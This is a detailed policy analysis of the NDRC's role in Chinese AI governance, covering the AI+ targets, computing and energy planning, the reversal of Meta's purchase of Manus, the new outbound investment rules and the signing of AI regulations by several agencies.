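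Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said at a news conference on 3 November 2026 that the NDRC would give priority to AI uses such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief, according to Xinhua. The NDRC will also continue to build national pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care. These bases bring together computing power, models and data to solve problems that many companies in an industry share. A developer whose model a base adopts could gain customers and practical experience that its rivals lack.

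The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, makes AI+ part of the country's main economic programme. It promises more computing power, better training data and research on more efficient ways to train and run models, and it encourages developers to explore paths towards general AI. It promises only feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that frontier models need. The Plan also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and for managing the risks of AI throughout its life cycle.

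None of the Plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI directly. The closest is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which should rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030.

### How a target reaches a city or a state company

The Plan divides its indicators into "binding" and "anticipatory" ones. For a binding indicator, such as the 17 percent cut in carbon emissions per unit of GDP, the government assigns shares of the task to regions and departments and holds them responsible. For an anticipatory one, it promises only to create favourable conditions. The digital industries' share is anticipatory, and the AI+ percentages are not in the table, so neither companies nor cities break a rule by failing to adopt AI.

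Local officials still have good reasons to pursue the targets. Each province must send its development plan to the NDRC, which checks it against the national one. National plans for particular fields also need this check before they go to the Party leadership or the State Council for approval. The NDRC can therefore delay a plan that ignores national priorities, which gives it something close to a veto over planners, though not over companies. Regions and departments also report to the Party on how they have carried out the Plan, and the Party assesses officials' performance, so a mayor who hopes for promotion has reason to announce an AI project even if the city doesn't need one.

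The state puts similar pressure on the companies it owns. The Plan calls for a system that evaluates how well they fulfil strategic missions. A state-owned power company might therefore buy an AI system before the purchase makes commercial sense, and such a customer can matter more to the developer than a subsidy.

The National Development Planning Law, which took effect on 12 March 2026, gives legal backing to the country's main policy blueprints, according to Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026). *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) shows the final text alongside three drafts from 2025. From the first draft onwards, Article 1 stated that the law's purposes were to regulate how officials make national plans and to ensure that they carry the plans out.

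The consultancy China Policy sees centralisation at the core of the law. Its *Two Sessions* explains that local governments and ministries used to adjust plans at their own discretion, which led to vanity projects, unrecorded spending and hidden debt. In AI, the law could make it harder for cities to neglect national priorities or to borrow for data centres without demand.

### Computing power

The NDRC was involved in computing infrastructure before it took on a wider role in AI. The "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme began in 2022 to move data processing from China's crowded east to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. It has since grown into a plan for a national network of data centres, which would let a customer in Shanghai use idle machines in Gansu. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that regions had mostly built for themselves, leaving scattered "islands" of computing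 power with different standards. The official layout now has eight national hubs, ten clusters and three regions that plan computing and electricity together.

NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said in June that China had 1,882 exaFLOPS of computing power for AI at the end of March, two and a half times as much as a year earlier. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. By the end of June the total was 2,185 exaFLOPS, according to an Economic Information Daily article that Xinhua republished.

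For a frontier developer, access to one large computing site matters more than China's total computing capacity. Completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the compute limit in MOFCOM's draft export list, in 90 days would take about 32 exaFLOPS of capacity if the chips reached 40 percent of their theoretical speed. That is only 1.5 percent of the national total, but the developer needs it in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections, on chips that work well together. A project under construction in Qingyang, in Gansu province, could provide about 108 exaFLOPS when complete.

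Li said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the national network, while the NDRC and other departments would coordinate and guide, according to a Science and Technology Daily report republished by Xinhua. MIIT officials promised in September to improve the China Computing Platform, which monitors computing resources nationwide and has an online marketplace with more than 2,000 computing products. The national network also has a monitoring and scheduling platform, which by July covered about 70 percent of China's AI computing resources. The two platforms seem to overlap, and the reports do not explain how the work is divided between them.

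A scheduling platform could become a means of control, since whoever runs it could give some customers priority in a shortage. The platform cannot yet do this, and Li acknowledged that the technology and procedures for monitoring and scheduling still needed a breakthrough. No public rule appears to let the NDRC cut off a developer through the platform, and a large company that trains on its own machines needs shared capacity less.

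### Electricity and money

Planners have more control over AI through electricity. In the first quarter of 2026, internet data services used 44 percent more power than a year earlier, while total consumption rose by 5.2 percent, according to Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure in latest energy plans*. Data centres may use 400 to 600 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to a projection in Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. Most renewable resources are in the north and most demand is on the south-eastern coast, so a data centre's location largely determines how easily it can get clean power.

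The National Energy Administration, which the NDRC oversees, led a four-agency plan in May 2026 to supply data centres with large amounts of green power, as reported in Trivium China's *Central regulators issue plan to support AI+energy integration* (2026). The energy plan for 2026 to 2030, which followed in June, coordinates the national computing hubs with large renewable energy bases, according to MLex's *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers* (2026). Dialogue Earth adds that computing infrastructure will face efficiency requirements and mandatory limits on energy consumption.

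Such limits have legal force under China's Energy Conservation Law, which bars projects that do not meet mandatory energy-saving standards from starting construction or, if already built, from starting operation. Local development and reform commissions, the NDRC's counterparts in provinces and cities, normally handle the reviews.

These powers could cause a long delay for the developer with the 90-day training run. Building near its engineers in Hangzhou would conflict with a plan that steers large data centres towards the hubs and lets other suitable regions expand only "moderately", for uses that need a fast response. Training can happen far from the user, so the developer has a weak case for an exception. The local commission may ask for a more efficient design before it approves the project, and the builder must also secure a grid connection and enough green power. None of these steps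 requires an official to give an opinion on the model, but each can take months.

The major projects identified in the Five-Year Plan are to get quicker approval, priority for land and central government money. Banks also look for signs of official support, so a place in a national plan should reassure their credit officers. The state-owned Bank of China said in September that it and its partners would provide at least 300 billion yuan (about US$45 billion) to the computing industry by 2030, supporting at least 100 important AI computing centres.

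Sheehan describes the NDRC as a "super ministry" with significant power over funding. The NDRC can use that power much more effectively to help a developer than to stop one. A company that cannot build its own data centre can rent capacity from a cloud provider or a state telecoms operator, and a company with private investors can do without state money. Renting may cost more and take longer to arrange, but once the company has the computing capacity, the NDRC has no comparable procedure for stopping the training run.

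### The National Data Administration

Data is the other resource the NDRC's system tries to supply. The National Data Administration took over three responsibilities from the CAC's Party office: the planning of "Digital China", the coordination of smart cities and digital public services, and the sharing of important information resources between industries and departments. It also took over work on the digital economy and data infrastructure from the NDRC itself.

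The CAC kept its powers over data security, personal information and transfers of data abroad. Sheehan says the powers were split because the CAC had concentrated on regulating data, while the leadership wanted an agency that would put data to productive use. The new agency's first director had earlier worked at the CAC, and Sheehan thinks the appointment may have been a political compromise.

The administration mainly helps AI developers. One of its officials, Luan Jie, said in November that China would build high-quality datasets, strengthen data labelling and make data easier to circulate. The Five-Year Plan names energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health care and finance as priorities for such datasets. A company that gets good hospital or factory records early could build a product that competitors cannot easily copy.

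A developer that accepts industrial records to improve its model for Chinese customers might later need a licence to export the model, because some of those records may count as "important data" under MOFCOM's draft export list.

### The coordinating role that nobody announced

AI+ gives the NDRC a public role in promoting the use of AI. It is less certain whether the NDRC also coordinates AI policy as a whole, including regulation.

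Sheehan links the coordinating role that the NDRC apparently received after ChatGPT's release to a wider policy change. After the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, the leadership was reconsidering how much to control them and how much to encourage them. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm it. He also does not know how the coordination works or whether it is effective.

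The NDRC's name on the main AI rules since 2023 supports the account, but a signature is weak evidence of lasting influence. According to CSET, the NDRC was listed first among the four bodies behind a May 2016 "Internet+" plan for the AI industry, ahead of MOST, MIIT and the CAC. MOST still took the lead a year later. The 2016 plan also means that the NDRC was involved in AI policy well before ChatGPT, beyond the computing projects that Sheehan mentions.

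NDRC officials' recent public remarks are better evidence. In November Wang went well beyond industrial policy to discuss AI legislation, safety standards, cooperation between regulators and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which by then had 38 founding members. The NDRC had already issued an action plan for international AI cooperation in July, reproduced by 第一财经, that covers data, computing, open-source models, technical standards, safety and ethics. A body that only promoted domestic industry would have little reason to publish such a plan. These examples show that the NDRC has a broad portfolio, but not that other ministries follow its lead.

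The 2024 talks on AI between China and the United States offer less support for Sheehan's account. China's statement listed the foreign ministry first, then MOST, then the NDRC and the CAC. If the leadership had made the NDRC the main coordinator in 2023, this list did not reflect that choice a year later. Diplomatic habit may explain the order, since MOST had also represented China at the British AI safety summit in 2023.

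The NDRC's influence also depends on the leaders above it, and Sheehan identifies three:

- He Lifeng, a vice premier, used to run the NDRC, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. He also heads the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission and leads economic talks with the United States.
- Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership group, has the NDRC in his State Council portfolio. He also chairs the Party's science and technology commission, whose office is MOST.
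- Li Qiang, the premier, heads the State Council, to which the NDRC reports. He is also vice-chair of the financial and economic commission, under Xi Jinping.

Sheehan says he does not know the combined effect of these ties. Ding's position looks useful for coordination because he has authority over both the NDRC and MOST and could settle disagreements between them. None of the three leads the commission that oversees the CAC, and the CAC answers to Cai Qi. The NDRC can therefore get top leaders to hear its views, but it cannot count on its own superiors to overrule the main AI regulator.

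### Growth and safety in one body

A commission responsible for economic growth may be tempted to weaken safety rules, because the benefits of AI adoption show up in its own statistics while other agencies deal with many of the consequences of an accident. If it also coordinates drafting AI rules, it can argue for lighter requirements before the public sees a draft. Ministries that depend on it for project approval or money have a reason to soften their objections.

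Sheehan's history fits this concern, since the leadership turned to the NDRC when it wanted to encourage technology companies more and control them less. The 2023 measures on generative AI fit too, since the NDRC co-signed the final version, which was milder than the CAC's draft. But no public record shows which body asked for which change. Companies and scholars had also criticised the draft, and the CAC may have had its own reasons for softening it.

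The NDRC's priorities can be seen in AI+, which sets percentages and dates for adoption but none for safety. National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NDRC's Wang set out five lines of work for the AI industry up to 2030, starting with innovation and ending with safety. Wang said that AI must remain under human control, but the specific risks on the list were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks. The list did not include AI-enabled hacking, which other Chinese bodies were already discussing.

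The government's preference for growth does not always prevail over regulation. In August 2025 the State Council called for faster development of companionship apps as part of AI+. The CAC's rules on AI companions still took effect less than a year later, and some providers will probably lose users and revenue as a result.

There is also a case for giving safety work to a body with economic power, because the CAC's fines for breaking its AI rules are small and TC260's framework is voluntary. The NDRC could help make compliance a condition of benefits that companies badly want, such as a place in a pilot base, cheap computing power or a contract with a state company. A developer that would ignore a fine of 200,000 yuan might carefully test its model for hacking ability if winning a large customer depended on the result.

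Energy policy offers a precedent for restricting projects that the NDRC also promotes. The NDRC and its energy agency want more data centres, but these must meet mandatory limits on energy use, and local commissions can refuse projects that fall short. Officials have reason to enforce the limits because the leadership has set a binding target for carbon emissions. AI safety has no equivalent target, so an official who approves a risky AI project faces less pressure than one who approves a data centre that wastes energy. The NDRC is also not publicly known to have withheld money or computing power because a model failed a safety test.

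Wang's November proposals could change this. According to Xinhua, the NDRC wants faster work on a comprehensive AI law, safety standards that cover the whole life of an AI system, regulatory "sandboxes" and mutual recognition of regulatory results. A sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This could reveal dangers before a wide release, but companies could also use it to avoid rules they find inconvenient.

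Mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's findings, saves companies from repeating tests and frees regulators' time, but it carries a similar risk. If other agencies accepted a CAC filing, which focuses on content, as general proof of safety, a model could pass through the whole system without anyone checking whether it can break into a power grid.

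## Review of foreign takeovers and investment: the Meta–Manus case

In April 2026 the NDRC's investment security review office ordered the reversal of the US company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that began in China and moved to Singapore. The deal had already closed, and neither company had its headquarters in China.

### What the review covers

Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law requires the state to review foreign investment that affects or may affect national security. It also makes the decision final, so a company cannot appeal to a higher agency or sue. The detailed rules are in the NDRC and Ministry of Commerce's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), in force since 18 January 2021. Under these measures, the two agencies jointly lead the review office. Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security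 review Rules*, a newsletter article, notes that the measures do not list the other departments involved.

The foreign investor or its Chinese partner must declare certain investments before making them. In defence industries and near military sites, a stake of any size must be declared. In other important sectors, including information technology and "key technologies", an investment must be declared only if it gives the investor actual control. An investor has control if it holds at least half the shares, or if it holds fewer but its votes can strongly influence the board or the shareholders' meeting. It also has control if it gains major influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

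The measures do not define "key technologies" or set a minimum price, so even the cheap purchase of a small AI laboratory could need a declaration. Any company or member of the public, including a rival bidder, can also suggest that the office review a deal.

| Stage | Time limit | What the office can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | 15 working days | No review needed, or start a general review |
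| General review | 30 working days | Clear the investment, or start a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, or longer in special circumstances | Clear it, clear it with conditions, or prohibit it |

The three stages add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks, and the parties cannot go ahead with the investment during that time. The wait can be longer, because time spent supplying extra documents does not count and changing the investment plan restarts the review period. The measures also set no limit on how long a special review can be extended.

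If the office prohibits an investment that the parties have already made, they must sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The measures do not provide for fines. Investors who refuse to declare an investment, supply false information or ignore conditions get a bad entry in the state's credit records, and other agencies can then penalise them.

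Few earlier cases are public. *No more middle ground* (Tao, 2026) mentions the American investment firm Carlyle's 2005 bid for the machinery maker XCMG, under older rules, and a 2018 deal between the retailers Yonghui and Zhongbai. Parties can withdraw an investment during a review, so the office may have stopped other deals without issuing a prohibition.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is a general-purpose agent that breaks a user's request into steps and assigns them to different language models. An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by the legal directory Chambers, traces its early development to a Beijing company founded in April 2022. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. A related company in Singapore dates from around 2023, before Manus was released publicly.

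The agent came out in March 2025 and quickly attracted users. That spring the company raised US$75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and a Benchmark partner joined its board. The investment led the US Treasury to look into a possible breach of American limits on funding sensitive technology, according to BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*. This was before the Chinese government had said anything about Manus.

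In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. Asia Times, summarising Chinese media, reported that Manus cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40 core members, whom it relocated. Manus also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked visitors from Chinese internet addresses. On 29 December 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports estimated at US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion.

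MOFCOM announced the first official inquiry on 8 January 2026, when its spokesperson, He Yadong, said that the ministry and other departments would assess whether the purchase complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. He did not mention the investment security review in the remarks translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. Geopolitechs expected MOFCOM to lead the investigation and thought China might not penalise Manus, since the company seemed to have left the country completely.

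The NDRC was involved by March. Asia Times wrote that Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao met NDRC officials in Beijing and were then reportedly barred from leaving China. Chambers, relying on the Wall Street Journal, describes this as guidance to stay for the time being rather than a formal exit ban. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April, the review office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The announcement was one sentence long and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted.

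Meta did not contest the order, according to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 12 June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August, Manus told its users that it would soon operate as an independent company again.

China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reported that Manus would delete data that some of those users had generated since 29 December, although they could back it up first and restore it afterwards. Other effects of the purchase are harder to reverse. Meta can return shares and close accounts, but its engineers will remember what they learned about the product during the months the two companies worked together.

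### How China claimed authority over a Singapore company

The review measures cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China. Meta bought a company in Singapore, so the order needed some link between that purchase and Chinese territory. The announcement gave no explanation, according to Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026). When reporters asked the foreign ministry the next day, it referred them to the "competent Chinese authorities", according to Zhao's *China's Foreign Ministry replies on Manus case* (2026).

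State-affiliated media and Chinese lawyers supplied the explanation instead. Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, told Chinese media that regulators look past where a company is registered to where its technology, data and talent came from. Three partners at the Beijing law firm JT&N developed the argument in CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026). They write that Manus's core business was still in Beijing when it decided to move its headquarters, and that the group then moved its key people and technology out step by step. They argue that regulators may treat those steps and the sale to Meta as one arrangement, which would make the sale a foreign investment in a Chinese business.

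One of those partners, Shen Ziying, was also the legal expert interviewed by Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-affiliated account, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. The two fullest defences of the decision therefore come partly from the same person. They probably reflect official thinking, but they are weak evidence that Chinese lawyers generally agree.

The law firm O'Melveny and the Chambers analysis both read the word "project" in the order as a sign that officials looked beyond any particular company to the business as a whole. This would explain why the order does not depend on which Beijing company developed Manus. Chambers identifies the developer as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, while the JT&N lawyers name Beijing Red Butterfly Technology. The order names neither company and does not list the code, data or people that belonged to the project.

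The published decision relies only on the security review. Chambers treats export control, data transfer and outbound investment as topics that officials said they would assess, without any published finding that Manus broke those rules. Only media reports mention a possible tax and currency investigation. Kenneth Zhou of the law firm JunHe thinks that concerns about technology exports, Chinese data and evasion of the rules all contributed to the prohibition (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). That is plausible, but it is an inference from the circumstances.

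Lawyers and analysts disagree most about how far the reasoning extends. The JT&N partners present it as the ordinary principle of substance over form. The Chambers author accepts much of it but warns that nobody can tell in advance how strong a connection to China must be. *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, by the consultancy Trivium China, suggests that Beijing might either rely on a Chinese company that still belonged to the group or argue that the technology should never have left China.

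Under the first theory, the founder of another start-up could escape the review by closing every Chinese office before selling. Under the second, a company that developed its product in Hangzhou in 2024 could still need the Chinese government's consent to a sale in 2030.

The procedure is also unclear. Yuyuan Tantian said that neither company had declared the deal. Under Article 16 of the measures, the office should then order the parties to declare by a deadline, and make them sell if they refuse. The April announcement instead used the language of a prohibition, which under Article 9 follows a special review of a declared investment. Either the companies made a late declaration that nobody has announced, or the office skipped steps described in its own rules. The companies could not force the office to explain, because no court can hear an appeal.

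The Chambers analysis suggests that officials probably negotiated with the companies before prohibiting the deal, because the measures provide for consultation, changes to the plan and conditional approval. A researcher at a MOFCOM think tank also told CCTV that regulators had consulted the parties. If there were negotiations, they may have mattered more than the published order, but outsiders know almost nothing about them.

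### Why the order came from the NDRC's office

MOFCOM at first had the more obvious grounds to act, since it controls technology exports and Manus had moved technology abroad. But its catalogue of controlled technologies fit Manus poorly. According to Chambers, the entry on AI interaction interfaces covered only technology specifically designed for Chinese and minority languages. Public information does not show that Manus used any such technology. Draft additions to the catalogue that would restrict high-performance agents came only in October, almost six months after the order.

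The security review was also better suited to reversing the acquisition. Export rules control the transfer of technology, and much of Manus's technology had already been transferred when MOFCOM began its inquiry. A penalty for that export would have left Meta owning the company, whereas the review measures expressly allow the office to undo a completed investment.

Yuyuan Tantian gave the related reason that export and data rules each deal with one element of a transaction, while a security review can consider the technology, staff, data and change of ownership together. Officials did not have to prove that a particular file or algorithm had left China illegally.

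MOFCOM announced the inquiry in January, but the NDRC announced the result and received most of the attention. MOFCOM still had a formal role in the decision, because it helps lead the office that made it. No public evidence shows which of the two pressed harder for a prohibition.

Trivium China doubted that the office could enforce its order against companies outside China, and suggested that Beijing might need to add charges of export violations, which can carry criminal liability. Meta complied, so this was unnecessary. The founders were reportedly unable to leave China, which may have added pressure, but Meta also has business reasons to avoid a long dispute with Beijing, and the public record does not show why it complied.

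### New rules on moving a company abroad

The investment security review applies when a foreign buyer makes an investment, and by then a company may have spent months moving its people and technology out of China. Rules issued in 2026 let officials act earlier.

The State Council adopted its Regulation on Outbound Investment on 17 April, ten days before the Manus order, and published it on 1 June, effective 1 July. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) describes it as the first State Council regulation to cover the subject comprehensively. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* mentions that some observers suspect the Manus case hastened the regulation. Officials, however, said the drafting took more than a year. The State Council had included legislation on outbound investment in its 2025 work plan, so the project began before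 Meta's purchase.

The regulation covers individuals living in China as well as companies. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that this may include founders who are not Chinese citizens but spend enough time in the country to run their business. Article 13 bars investors from transferring prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across the border or arranging training overseas. They need permission to transfer restricted technology in these ways. Han Kun advises AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can access model parameters or domestic research systems.

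Article 15 creates a security review of outbound investment, which the NDRC and MOFCOM conduct with other departments. The review covers both the original investment and later sales of overseas assets. According to Mayer Brown, Article 28 lets officials order the parties to undo a completed deal. In June, the review's procedure and thresholds were still missing.

The table applies these rules to the steps that Manus took.

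| What Manus did | Rules at the time | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the business under a Singapore company | Outbound investment rules aimed at enterprises | Rules also cover individual founders, and officials can review the move itself for security |
| Moved core engineers abroad | Some investors saw this as a legal grey area | Counts as a transfer if the technology is prohibited or restricted; the draft export list would restrict high-performance agents |
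| Sold control to Meta | Investment security review | Investment security review, and possibly an outbound review of the sale |

Law firms disagree about the maximum fine. Freshfields puts it at 1 percent of the investment and Han Kun at 10 percent, which would be US$20 million or US$200 million on a US$2 billion deal. Han Kun adds that officials can confiscate illegal gains and ban an investor from outbound investment for one to three years. The ban or an order to sell could hurt a founder more than either fine.

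The NDRC then revised its own measures on outbound investment. It published the new measures on 22 October, and they replaced the 2017 rules on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). They improve reporting on serious overseas incidents and large reinvestments abroad. They also expand filing and approval requirements and apply to more kinds of investors, according to China Briefing's *New China ODI Measures in Effect 1 December* (2026).

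Projects in sensitive countries or sectors need the NDRC's approval in advance. *China's NDRC issues updated outbound investment rules* (Chu, 2026) gives weapons development and cross-border water resources as examples of sensitive sectors. Neither would normally include a start-up opening an office in Singapore. The State Council's security review is therefore probably the greater risk for an AI company, because it depends on national security rather than a fixed list of sectors.

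### Reported limits on American money

A start-up can also accept foreign money without selling control. Suppose an American fund buys 8 percent of the start-up behind the invented chatbot Heron and gets no special rights. The fund does not have actual control, so neither side has to declare the investment under the 2021 measures. If the fund also gets a veto over the choice of chief scientist, it may have major influence over the company's staff and technology, and the investment could have to be declared.

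Officials reportedly decided to close this gap for leading AI companies. On 24 April, three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private firms to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, was among those firms.

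Reuters, relaying the report, also named the start-up StepFun. It first wrote that regulators had told ByteDance about similar limits, then corrected this to say that regulators had "decided on" them, so it is unclear whether ByteDance had received any instruction. No Chinese official confirmed the report, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

These limits appear to be informal guidance, with no published text that a company could read or challenge. The outbound regulation does not cover them, because it governs money and assets that Chinese investors place abroad. Yet a firm such as Moonshot would have good reason to obey. Refusing one investor is easier than arguing with the NDRC, and Moonshot was considering a stock market listing, which would require the cooperation of other officials.

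The securities regulator is also tightening access to foreign capital. The law firm Withers says the regulator now wants Chinese companies to list in Hong Kong directly rather than through offshore holding companies, a structure long popular with foreign investors. Manus had a similar structure. The JT&N lawyers say its founder and investors held the Beijing company through companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong.

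Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI systems. A Chinese founder who wants American money may therefore need to satisfy two governments, and founders moved to Singapore partly to avoid both. Trivium China sees a risk for Beijing in closing that route, because ambitious founders may start their companies outside China instead. But if officials do nothing, a company as important as DeepSeek could follow Manus abroad.

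### Ownership and what a model can do

The Manus order determined who could own the business. It did not require a safety test, limit the tasks the agent could perform or require Manus to withdraw it. Manus said in August that it would continue serving millions of users worldwide. Separating Manus from Meta would not make the agent any less able to carry out a cyberattack.

The office could influence a model more directly by attaching conditions to an approval. It might approve a foreign investor's stake only if the weights and the research team stayed in China. But it can impose conditions only on an investment under review. A developer with only Chinese funding could train a much more dangerous model without dealing with the office.

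The review also does not stop foreigners from obtaining a Chinese model without buying its developer. If Moonshot publishes the weights of a new Kimi model, Meta can download them the same day, even though a bid by Meta for the company would almost certainly fail.

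## Where the remits overlap and how disputes are settled

MOFCOM opened the inquiry into the sale of Manus, and an office inside the NDRC ended it. Other questions in Chinese AI policy also pass from one body to another, because several bodies can often claim the same subject. Two bodies can stand in three relations to a given act:

- Overlap means that both may rule on it. To test for overlap, take one thing that one company does and list everyone who could lawfully forbid or punish it. An app that uses an algorithm to charge loyal customers more than new ones may break the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms. It may also break consumer law, which the State Administration for Market Regulation enforces.
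- Conflict means that their rules or aims pull apart. The test is whether a company that does everything one body wants will end up disobeying or disappointing the other.
- A gap means that neither they nor anyone else may rule. The test is to look for an official who could lawfully stop the act. If the start-up behind the invented chatbot Heron trains a model to find software flaws and keeps it in-house, probably no official could stop it because of what the model can do. A power that officials have but do not use is not a gap.

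A company can have duties to two agencies without their remits overlapping. For example, filing a chatbot with the CAC and registering an export of the same model with MOFCOM concern different acts. Where remits do overlap, under the penalty law the agency that opens a case first normally keeps it, and the company pays only one fine for one act, at the highest level that any of the rules provides.

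### Bargaining among agencies

"Fragmented authoritarianism" is the best-known theory of how Chinese agencies deal with one another. The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set it out in *Policy Making in China* (1988), which studied energy projects such as offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces. Bodies of equal rank could not give each other orders, so a large project needed the agreement of many of them, and any of them could delay it. Disputes they could not settle went to the top leaders, and the bargaining often resumed when officials carried out the decision.

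Applied to AI, the theory predicts that agencies will hurry to claim new subjects, that a rule will become narrower or milder as more bodies sign it, and that leaders, not courts, will settle serious disputes. The rival view, that the agencies divide the work sensibly, predicts that each will lead in its own field year after year and mostly stay out of the others.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing, calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design". It argues that since the 2022 Party congress, Xi Jinping has balanced senior leaders' portfolios and avoided putting all of AI under one leader. This differs from the original theory, which held that fragmentation was largely a by-product of a huge bureaucracy. If Xi wants the agencies to check one another, he has little reason to settle their disputes permanently in one agency's favor.

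### Who signs the rules

The table lists the bodies that issued the main AI documents, in the order they signed. The list up to April 2023 comes from *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023).

| Date | Document | Issuing bodies in order |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Guiding opinions on online algorithms | CAC, Party publicity department, education, MOST, MIIT, police, culture, market regulator, broadcasting regulator |
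| December 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, police, market regulator |
| November 2022 | Rules on deepfakes | CAC, MIIT, police |
| April 2023 | Draft measures on generative AI | CAC |
| July 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | CAC, NDRC, education, MOST, MIIT, police, broadcasting regulator |
| March 2025 | Labelling measures | CAC, MIIT, police, broadcasting regulator |
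| December 2025 | Draft measures on human-like AI | CAC |
| December 2025 | Opinions on AI in manufacturing | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, education, MOFCOM, state assets regulator, market regulator, National Data Administration |
| April 2026 | Trial measures on AI ethics review | MIIT, then nine others |
| April 2026 | Interim measures on human-like AI | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, police, market regulator |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC, NDRC, MIIT |
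| October 2026 | Announcement on AI exports | MOFCOM, MOST |

The NDRC does not sign all of the CAC's rules. It first appears as a signatory in July 2023, listed second. It did not sign the 2025 labelling measures, but it was again listed second on both of the CAC's main documents of spring 2026.

The Ministry of Commerce signed none of the documents led by the Cyberspace Administration. It was listed fifth among the signatories of the manufacturing opinions, which CSET translated and which promote the industry more than they regulate it. It was listed first on the export announcement, which it led.

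The first signature is good evidence of who led the drafting. The CAC published the drafts on generative AI and human-like AI on its own, and it is the first signatory on the final texts. MOFCOM is listed before MOST on the export announcement, although MOST comes earlier in the State Council's standard list of ministries.

The NDRC's place as second signatory is much weaker evidence. The standard list begins with foreign affairs, defence, the NDRC, education, MOST and MIIT, and the other signatories of the 2023 measures follow the CAC in that order. The NDRC will therefore usually come second on any CAC rule it signs, whether it rewrote half the text or only approved it. The real change since 2022 is that it signed at all, which fits Sheehan's account of an unannounced coordinating role.

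Comparing a draft with the final text can reveal more. The CAC's draft on human-like AI covered products and services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final version covers only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. The scope narrowed as four more bodies signed, much as the generative AI measures had become milder in 2023. Lieberthal and Oksenberg would predict both changes, although public comments on the drafts may also explain them.

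One signatory may answer for a joint document after publication. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) credited the agent guidelines to all three signatories, but only a CAC official answered the questions in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Comments on the human-like AI draft also went to a CAC email address.

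### Foreign AI chips

In July 2025 the United States allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to resume selling the H20 in China, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy American export controls. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden means of outside access or control. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

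The CAC already had a formal way to keep a foreign chip out of important systems. In May 2023 it announced that products of the American memory maker Micron had failed a cybersecurity review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It announced no such finding about the H20. Instead, companies received informal instructions, which outsiders know about mostly from press reports citing unnamed sources.

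In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had all been involved in discouraging purchases of the H20. In September it reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The newspaper reported in October that customs officers had then increased their checks on chip shipments at major ports. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips.

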